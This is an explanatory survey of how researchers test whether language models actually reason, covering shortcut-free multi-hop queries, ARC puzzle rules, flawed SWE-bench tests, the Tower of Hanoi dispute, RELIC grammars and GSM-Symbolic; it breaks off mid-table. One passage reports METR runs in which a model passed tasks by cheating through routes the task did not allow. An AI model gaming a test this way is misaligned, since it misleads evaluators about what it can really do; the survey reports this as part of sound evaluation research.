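# Methods for evaluating the reasoning a language model actually performs

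## What it means to ask how a model reached its answer

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers mostly test these models by giving them problems with known answers and counting how many they get right. The score does not show how a model reached any particular answer. This matters because two models with the same score may have reached their answers in different ways, and so may perform quite differently on the next problem.

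Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss an unfinished sentence about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct ending is "United States". A model might repeat the whole statement from its training text. It might rely on association, since the actress's name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and "United States" is a fair guess after the words "the country of", regardless of who the sentence is about. Or it might combine the facts that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Games.

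Yang and colleagues wanted to count only answers that came from combining facts. They judged 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts, so they built a set of 7,232 queries in which the name and the answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded cases where a model wrote down the linking fact before answering. When a model knew both facts separately, the best of the 41 models they tested combined them correctly about 80% of the time if the linking fact was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. The linking fact in the Johansson sentence is a year, 1984, so a model of that generation that completed the sentence correctly without written steps had probably used an association, though its answer would look the same if it had used the year.

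### From text prediction to written reasoning

Training allows all of these routes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the first phase, which produces a base model. Developers give a model the beginning of a document, such as a book, a news article or a piece of code, and adjust the model until it predicts the continuation well. They argue that if a text asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, a model needs the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication to continue it correctly. That seems right for an arbitrary product, but 12 × 12 must appear very often in the training text, so a model could predict the answer just as well by recalling it. This training rewards a good prediction whatever computation produced it.

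Developers then train the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. This second phase produces the assistant models that most people use. An assistant may answer at once or first write intermediate text, which researchers call a chain of thought.

A reasoning model is one that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained an early one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that training rewarded accurate answers and a prescribed format, and that as it went on, the responses grew longer and the model began to go back over what it had written, often after a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a similar method for testing, in which a rule-based grader extracts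 the final answer and checks it against the known one. Neither the accuracy reward nor the test grade depends on whether the steps in between were sound, or on whether the answer depended on them.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

To say how a model reached its answer, a researcher needs names for the different ways it could have done so. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers three definitions, each with a test item that fits it.

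They define memorization as the ability to reproduce, almost word for word, text that the model has seen before. It typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof (the answer is "appeal to ignorance"). Nobody could work out that name from the question without having seen it before.

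Comprehension here means using learned associations that still hold when the text is paraphrased, so a model can get the answer without working through any steps. For example, one question asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and a model can choose the option "populated areas" just by linking "people" with "populated". The term may be misleading, since in ordinary speech "comprehension" is a compliment.

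Reasoning is then a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, by way of intermediate concepts. The formal version starts from an input x and passes through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Each f is a step, and the state reached so far determines which step comes next. The process evaluates a halting condition H(x, s) after every step and stops at the first state where H equals 1, which means the goal has been reached. The number of steps, k, therefore depends on the input, so a process that always takes exactly three steps does not qualify, however sophisticated those steps are. For example, one can find the smallest prime factor of a number by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. This search takes one trial for 94 and four for 91, and no fixed number of trials is right for every input.

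A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, so it cannot add steps within a pass when a problem is harder. It can add steps by writing intermediate results down and reading them back. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want evaluators to score the written steps as well as the answer. However, the theoretical limit concerns problems that need more and more sequential steps as the input grows, and many test questions are short enough to solve in a single pass.

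Whether the Johansson sentence involves reasoning depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues call it reasoning when a model silently combines two facts. Under the search definition, the case is borderline at best. The second lookup depends on the result of the first, but there are always two steps, and the model doesn't decide when to stop.

The three names describe what a model does with an item more than the item itself. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate this with contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to search for the solution to a fourth. After 10,000 of them, it may only need to apply a familiar pattern, and if the same question was in the training data, it can simply recall the answer. Their example of a reasoning item asks for the flaw in an argument about preschool programmes.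 They say that memorization and association alone cannot answer it, but this would be false for a model that had seen the item in training.

Other researchers define reasoning differently. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines it much more broadly, as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge, and includes intuitive judgement and dealing with the physical world. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning in terms of output, with a model typically producing intermediate "thoughts" together with an answer. A model that completes the Johansson sentence in two words has not reasoned in this typical sense, even if it used 1984 as an intermediate step.

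In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) doubts that "reasoning" is the right word for what language models do. Reasoning is usually defined as thinking logically and systematically, whereas a language model maps a context to probabilities for the next piece of text, and nothing in its training enforces logical consistency. In his view, the field has come to call a certain format of output "reasoning", and "inference", in the statistical sense, would be a better term. He proposes measuring whether a model's predictions stay nearly the same when the input changes in ways that preserve its logic, which researchers can do without agreeing on what to call the result.

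The search definition is precise, and it separates cases that a score groups together. But an evaluator who adopts it decides what counts as reasoning before looking at any model. If a model reliably solved problems by a procedure the definition does not cover, the evaluator would have to classify that procedure as association or revise the definition. A prior account like this is an assumed specification, whether it concerns the task, the right answer, the proper steps or the measure of difficulty.

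### Two models with the same score

Evaluators can ask whether a model can solve a problem, what process it used, and whether it would use that process in other conditions. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. Suppose a model completes the Johansson sentence correctly by association. If evaluators replace the actress with someone born in Norway in the same year, combining the two facts still leads to the United States, but an association with the person's name may well lead to Norway. The first correct answer shows that the model can solve the problem, but not which process it used or how it will respond to the changed sentence.

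*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) applies two cautions from experimental psychology to language models. Behaviour consistent with an ability may have another explanation, so experiments need controls. A model may also have an ability it fails to show, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong. Psychologists call this the distinction between performance, what someone does on an occasion, and competence, what they are able to do.

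Two models can get the same score on one run of a test even if one is more consistent in which problems it solves. Suppose each gets five of ten problems right. Model A always solves the same five and always fails the other five, while Model B solves each problem half the time.

A second run will very probably tell the two models apart. Model A will repeat its results exactly, while Model B has a 1 in 1,024 chance (one half multiplied by itself ten times) of repeating its results on all ten problems. Over five runs, each problem has a 1 in 16 chance of giving Model B five identical results (all right or all wrong), so on average fewer than one of its ten problems will do so, compared with all ten for Model A.

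Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplies the general form. The variance of a score on a single question splits into two parts. Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance from the different answers that a model gives to the same question. For these two models the total is the same and the parts are reversed:

| | Model A | Model B |
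|---|---|---|
| Expected score on one run | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Data variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Prediction variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Problems with five identical results in five runs | 10 | 0.6 on average |

Psychologists cannot repeat a question in this way with human subjects. As Wang points out, people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a researcher can put the same question to a model afresh as often as the budget allows.

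Real models fall somewhere between the two. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, compared with about 6% if each result were a coin toss. These models were therefore much more like Model A, though their results varied on about a fifth of the problems. The figure should not be assumed to apply to other tests, because Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps the randomness in a model's word choice fairly low, and their benchmark had few problems of medium difficulty.

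Stable results still do not reveal a process. Model A may have worked out its five solutions or memorized them, and it would look equally steady either way. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, lists five ways of getting half of a mathematics test wrong:

1. The test-taker knows the techniques for half the questions and is stumped by the rest.
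2. The test-taker could do every question but gets tired or distracted.
3. The test-taker could do every question but fails on half of them at random, in a way nobody can predict or explain.
4. The test-taker could do every question but is sensitive to phrasing, and fails at "solve for X" where "find X" would have gone well.
5. The test-taker is playing a student of unspecified skill and, after one stray mistake, keeps making it because that is what the character would do.

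When people mark a human exam, they assume that errors come from ignorance or fatigue, which justifies reading the score as a measure of what the student knows. Nostalgebraist held that language models fail in the other three ways all the time. A base model can fail like the role-playing student because it predicts how a text continues, and a text with a mistake in it quite likely continues with more mistakes.

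Repeating the test distinguishes only some of these cases. Random failure would look like Model B. Sensitivity to phrasing would look like Model A, because the same wording causes the same failure each time, and a researcher who only repeated the test would mistake it for ignorance. The researcher would have to reword the questions to distinguish the two. If the cause is fatigue, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, shuffling the questions should change which ones the model gets wrong. If a model is playing a character and answers all ten questions in one continuous text, each run should be good throughout or bad throughout, depending on whether the model slips early.

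The list dates from the time of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and by the end of 2021 its author no longer endorsed everything in the essay. Developers have since trained assistants to answer accurately, so assistants are presumably less likely to play the part of the weak student. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant is still a character the underlying model simulates, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Either way, the list is still useful as a set of rival explanations for a score of 50%.

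### Where an evaluator starts

One way to choose between such explanations is specification-based evaluation, in which researchers start with an assumed specification and compare what the model does with it. Yang and colleagues, for example, decided beforehand which two facts a model had to combine and which routes to the answer counted as shortcuts. Others can repeat the results, which can contradict the researcher's expectations, but the approach is likely to miss anything the researcher did not think to specify.

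The other way is to observe the model first, with no fixed account of what it should be doing, and form questions from what it does. Hagendorff and colleagues mention earlier proposals to borrow from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and some individual researchers have carried out something like field studies of particular models. An observer can notice a kind of failure that no test designer imagined, but can also see patterns that are not there. Calling anything a failure also requires some standard of correctness, however informal.

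Most studies mix the two. Nostalgebraist arrived at the five explanations after reading tens of thousands of samples of model output, then stated them in terms of a test with an answer key. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic judge to define a correct program, but they ran the models to see how successes were distributed across the problems instead of specifying in advance how they should be.

Some of the evidence about how a model reached its answer comes from tests scored against an existing account of correct reasoning, from changes to the problem or how it is presented, from the reasoning models write down, and from measurements inside the network. The rest comes from individual researchers' long, close observation of models, from records of ordinary use, and from cases where a model appears to recognise that it is being tested.

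## Tests built on an assumed account of correct reasoning

A mistake in how a test defines the task, the correct answers, the expected steps or the measure of difficulty can change a model's score without any change in the model. Researchers have found such mistakes in well-known tests, sometimes after others had already drawn conclusions from the results.

### The task

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and asks the solver to apply the same transformation to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set of the same kind, has 480 puzzles built around 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside". Evaluators usually check only the final grid.

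Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute also wanted to know which rule a model had found. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for a grid and a statement of the rule, and scored the two separately. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched what the designers intended, those that fitted the examples by another pattern, and those that did not fit them.

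In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits all the examples but produced the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but if the row is 8, 2, 5, the intended answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

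These rules use colour numbers because evaluators normally give models each grid as a table of digits, one digit per colour. The designers meant the numbering to be arbitrary, but digits have an order that colours lack, so a model reading the table can find patterns that a person looking at the picture cannot see. The benchmark treats the text and picture versions as the same task, although they differ slightly.

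When the puzzles were given as text, o3 at medium effort got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People, who worked from pictures, got 73.0%. However, the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. With pictures and no tools, all the models scored below 7%, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid, but a substantial share of their rules were still the intended ones. The grid score therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules from text and understated how well they found them from pictures.

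This assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that a model's grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. That makes the rules informative, but a model could also produce a grid another way and then state a rule that fits it. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the earlier study that supplied the human rules collected them only for correctly solved puzzles.

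Whether an unintended rule is a failure of reasoning depends on the claim under test. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, only mismatched with the human abstraction. The designers' rule is the right standard for testing whether a model reasons about objects and space as people do. But if the claim is only that the model can find a regularity in unfamiliar data, sorting by colour number is a good solution to the task it received.

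A rule that works by coincidence should fail on further grids, and checking this requires no judgement about wording. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The model with the highest average solved about 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten on about 1% of puzzles. If it had the right rule for 63% of puzzles and solved no grids on the rest, the figure would be 63%. The result lies between these. However, a model can also miss a grid by making a mistake while applying the right rule, so the missed grids cannot be used to tell how many rules were wrong.

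### The answer key

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model edits a project's code, and automatic tests serve as the answer key by checking whether the edit works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole set.

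The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The two faults could make each other worse. If a test accepts only the function name that the original programmer chose, and the problem never mentions that name, a model that remembers the original solution will pass where one that works out its own will fail. The score would then favour memorization over reasoning.

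OpenAI chose problems that models failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is a poor way to find tests that accept broken code, because those tests produce passes. Mondorf and colleagues avoided this bias by reviewing every puzzle before they tested any model. They found that 6.2% of the puzzles had an inconsistent rule or examples that left the rule ambiguous, and corrected those puzzles.

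Even with sound tests, evaluators have to decide which passes count. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, some runs involved cheating, where the model passed by a route that the task did not allow. The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider either figure robust.

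When a model cheats on a test, neither a pass nor a fail is clearly the right score, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. It does show that the model can get the test to record a pass, which may take considerable skill.

### The expected steps

An evaluator can assess more than a model's final answer by specifying what the intermediate steps of a sound solution should look like. The best-known and most disputed example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually, and used a simulator to check every move.

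One of these was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

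Ten disks therefore take at least 1,023 moves, and fifteen take at least 32,767. Shojaee and colleagues did not require the shortest solution, but the model had to write out every move, and it failed if any move was illegal.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on hard puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, though they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

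#### Whether the answers were too long to write

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run into their output length limits. He estimated that each move takes ten tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the models that Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely could write at most 64,000 tokens. The table applies his estimate to several puzzle sizes. Its last column shows how often a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake.

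| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

On this estimate, no model with that limit could write out the moves for thirteen or more disks, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks from their revised version. But the collapse begins at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up a small fraction of the limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short by choice. He cites one that stopped partway through its list and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer from getting too long.

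The need to save space probably explains some failures, but not the typical one. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move usually comes around the 40th or 50th of the 255 moves. A model that was only saving space would produce an incomplete list of legal moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested directly whether answer length explained the failures. They kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Having two copies of the model take turns gave worse results, and the pair often cycled through legal moves without making progress. They ran only ten trials per setting on one model, but short answers should have helped much more if length were the main obstacle.

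Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. The models could evidently produce the general method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have remembered it, and writing it does not require them to track the positions of the disks.

#### Whether the problems had solutions

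In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, and scored the models as failing. Lawsen pointed out that no solution exists for more than five pairs with a boat that size, so the scoring would have penalized a model for correctly saying the puzzle was unsolvable.

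Shojaee and colleagues removed these items and replied that their finding stood, because most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only eleven moves. That may be true of the models they tested, but the failure does not seem to have been general even among models of that period. Their three-pair puzzle used a two-person boat, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with crossings in a boat of that size.

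The number of moves in a puzzle is a poor guide to how much thought it needs. Gemini also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which has a simple solution. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats. Each pair stays together throughout, so no move breaks the rule. Each round trip moves one more pair across, and the last trip takes two, which makes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with only five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

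#### Whether the models should have had tools

Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run code. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that this forces a model to work through thousands of steps that it would normally leave to a program. Without tools, o4-mini failed to solve a river crossing with five pairs, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved a crossing with twenty pairs. It ran a simulation, found that its first plan was wrong, and switched to moving people in pairs. GPT-4o, which also had Python, submitted a flawed plan without noticing the error. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often o4-mini would succeed.

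Shojaee and colleagues compare their rule against tools to a mathematics exam that forbids software, since the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison works for a test of unaided execution but is less convincing for a test of understanding, because o4-mini used its tools to check its plan and then replaced it, which most people would call reasoning. Tool access is part of the harness, the software around a model, and the harness affects scores on many other tests too.

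Khan and colleagues also point out that small errors compound. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. Its success rate can therefore seem to collapse suddenly as the number of moves rises steadily, even if nothing about its reasoning has changed.

The reported failures do not quite fit a constant error rate per move, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, as it would with 99.9% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would also solve eight disks 77% of the time, but its accuracy there was close to zero. If its first error typically came around the 50th move, its error rate was about 2% per move, and it would solve five disks only about half the time. So the error rate per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's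 word choice, and its accuracy still collapsed. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model that always picks its most likely next word can still pick a wrong one.

#### What remains

The best-supported result is that reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably carry out a procedure by hand over a few hundred moves, even one they could write as a program. Both sides largely agree on this. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and another of the four puzzles, Checkers Jumping, cites recent work that attributes such failures more to execution errors than to an inability to plan. It argues that models need a task broken into parts to stay accurate. Gemini still failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split up its answers, so presumably it matters how the task is divided.

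Shojaee and colleagues find it especially revealing that models did no better when given an algorithm, because following instructions should be easier than finding a method. This is a fair point for the Tower of Hanoi, though models that already knew the method had little to gain from being told it. The researchers repeated the experiment on Checkers Jumping to rule out that explanation. But the algorithm they supplied there tries possible moves one after another and backtracks when it gets stuck, so following it means carrying out a search, which is no easier than what the model would have done anyway.

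Whether the remaining failure counts as a failure of reasoning depends on which steps one expects the model to take. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which each move leads from one state to the next, so by their definition a model that loses track of the disks has stopped reasoning correctly. Someone who wanted to know whether the model understood the puzzle might accept the program as sufficient evidence. The experiments cannot show which standard is right, and they fall well short of supporting the claim of "fundamental barriers".

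### The measure of difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the number of moves is not a reliable way to compare difficulty between different kinds of puzzle. The models they tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed river-crossing puzzles that needed about 10. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a task for which computer science already has a well-developed account of difficulty.

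RELIC stands for "Recognition of Languages In-Context". A model receives a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to say whether the grammar can produce a given string. A very small grammar might have these rules:

S → X Y, X → P Q, Y → Q P, P → red, Q → blue

Starting from S and replacing each capital letter gives "red blue blue red", the only string this grammar can produce. The string "blue red blue red" has the same symbols in the wrong order, so the answer is no. The real test uses 200 randomly generated grammars, with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. In a large grammar, there are many ways to produce each part of a string, but most of them don't lead to the full string.

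A standard method looks at every stretch of the string, every place where that stretch could be split in two, and every rule that could join the halves. A string of length ℓ has about ℓ²/2 stretches, and each has up to ℓ places to split. With G rules, the work is therefore proportional to

G × ℓ³

Doubling the size of the grammar doubles the work, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight. The exact amount a language model must write to solve the problem step by step in every case is unknown. Petty and colleagues put it between G × ℓ^1.7 and G × ℓ⁶, where G is the size of the grammar and ℓ is the length of the string, so the amount must grow faster than the length of the string.

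The eight models they tested in spring 2025 did not. For the five OpenAI models, token counts rose more slowly than string length, peaked early at about a tenth of the limit, and then fell. Accuracy dropped quickly somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. o3 had the highest overall accuracy, 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but it too came close to chance on the largest grammars. For very long strings, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered yes almost every time, while GPT-4.1 mostly answered no.

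Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the GPT-4.1 models' responses into those that tried to derive the string from the rules, or to prove that this was impossible, and those that relied on how likely the string looked. The models often worked from the rules on short strings, but increasingly guessed as strings grew longer. This shift came at about the length where they began to write less. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string for lacking a certain symbol, but the reason was invalid because that symbol was not in the grammar at all.

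OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must also have started guessing, because their token counts fell in the same way and the correct method would have needed more tokens. They call this "quiet quitting". This is a clever use of a theory of difficulty, because it lets them draw a conclusion about hidden reasoning from its length alone.

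The theory describes the worst case, though. Some strings have an obvious flaw that a solver could spot quickly, and Petty and colleagues say their wrong strings, which they generated at random, are easier to reject than carefully altered ones. A careful model might therefore write less than the formula predicts. But if the models had been using such shortcuts successfully, their accuracy would not have fallen to near chance. Together, the falling token counts and accuracy are good evidence that the models were not carrying out the full method. They are weaker evidence about what o3 and o4-mini did instead, which could have been guessing or making a shortened attempt that went wrong.

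"Quitting" also implies that the models could have solved the hardest items by trying harder, which is doubtful. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, G × ℓ³ is 62.5 million. This counts small operations, not tokens, and a clever solver would skip most of them, but a model might well be unable to write out the rest. The same problem arises with fifteen disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The early decline is more informative because it begins on short strings, with most of the token limit unused.

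Neither G nor ℓ, as measures of difficulty, reflects how familiar a model is with the standard method. Each grammar is almost certainly new to a model, but the method is not, and a model that saw more examples of it in training has an advantage. Success on RELIC would therefore show that a model can apply a known method to a new case, but not that it can invent one. Petty and colleagues also warn that their figures for rule-based reasoning may be too high, because GPT-5 classified the type of strategy without checking every step.

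### What these tests do best

A precise specification lets a researcher be certain about things that are otherwise matters of opinion. The simulator in the Apple study could identify the exact move where a solution went wrong, and a parser can determine whether a grammar produces a string of 50 symbols, which few people could do reliably by eye. No comparable check exists for more open-ended work, such as judging an essay or a business plan.

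Other researchers can also repeat the test. The RELIC software can generate new grammars, including larger ones, whenever models improve or old items leak into training data. Altering the problems in an existing benchmark can provide some of the same benefit.

Differences between models are easier to interpret when every model is tested on the same items. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning on identical puzzles, which separates the effect of the written reasoning from most other differences between models. Petty and colleagues checked whether different models do poorly on the same grammars, even among grammars of similar size. They mostly do, so something besides size that their measure missed makes a grammar difficult.

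Such tests are most useful for showing that a specific claim is false. Asking for a few moves at a time did not fix the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, so long answers were probably not the main cause. Gemini took 100 pairs across the river, so river crossings are not beyond reasoning models in general. Lawsen could prove that some of the original crossings were impossible because Shojaee and colleagues had stated exactly the number of pairs, the size of the boat and the rules.

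## Changing the problem to see whether the method carries over

GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, includes one about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. A model will output 18 whether it has memorized the answer or works it out. If a researcher changes the 16 to 20, a model that works out the answer should output 26, while one that has memorized it may well still output 18.

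This test is a form of controlled variation, in which researchers change one feature of a problem or prompt and hold the rest fixed to see what the model's behaviour depends on. A general method should still work after any change that leaves the problem's logic intact, whereas recall or a shortcut should not. Researchers can run the test without looking inside the model or deciding which steps it ought to take. They still have to decide which changes leave the logic intact and make the problem no harder, and most disputes about these tests are over that decision.

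### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tested models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. The study also tested whether a model could give the number that follows another in each base, to distinguish errors in addition from a failure to understand the base. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing while 9 and 11 are rare, so comparing them helps separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. On this and other altered tasks, the models of the time had some success but did consistently worse than on the usual versions.

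In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, keeping the procedure the same and varying how likely the answer was. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. A model that only shifted letters would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 was probably guessing in part from what sounded plausible. Guessing alone would not get 13% of the unlikely messages right, though.

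*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer caused drops of up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models could not reason logically and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

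Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it notable that scores varied so much between the 50 sets of new versions, but this much variation would be unsurprising in any model that makes occasional mistakes. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Each set has only 100 problems, so if a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each one, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points. The gaps still show that the models sometimes failed at problems they could solve with other numbers.

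### Whether the drop was real

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all fairly small and with publicly available weights. Their analysis allowed each of the 100 templates to have its own difficulty, instead of treating the new versions as 5,000 unrelated problems. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

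Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once the size of the numbers was taken into account, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For phi-2, the change disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the sums, which suggests that phi-2 mostly set the problems up properly but made mistakes in the arithmetic. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

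A drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems, so a result that isn't statistically significant may still be real. It also seems unlikely that the scores of 21 of 25 models would shift in the same direction without a common cause. That cause could be leaked test questions or larger numbers in the changed problems.

There is less evidence on newer models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three small models, including Qwen3-4B, still scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. For larger models, the closest comparison is *A2RBench* (2026), a set of 1,054 abstract reasoning tasks, some of which appear a second time with different symbols. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same overall accuracy, 40.9% and 39.0%, but replacing the symbols lowered Gemini's accuracy by 4.6 points and GPT-5's by 17.7. GPT-5 apparently relied much more on the particular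 symbols, a difference not visible in the overall scores.

### One problem at three levels

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) sorted such changes into three levels, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The ladder runs from noticing associations, through predicting the effects of an intervention, to reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The first level, "observe", uses the original problem. The second, "mutate", changes the problem's details but keeps its logic. The third, "imagine", keeps the original text and adds a statement that revises it. The table shows how the levels could apply to the egg problem, which Xu and colleagues also use.

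| Level | Change | Possible wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
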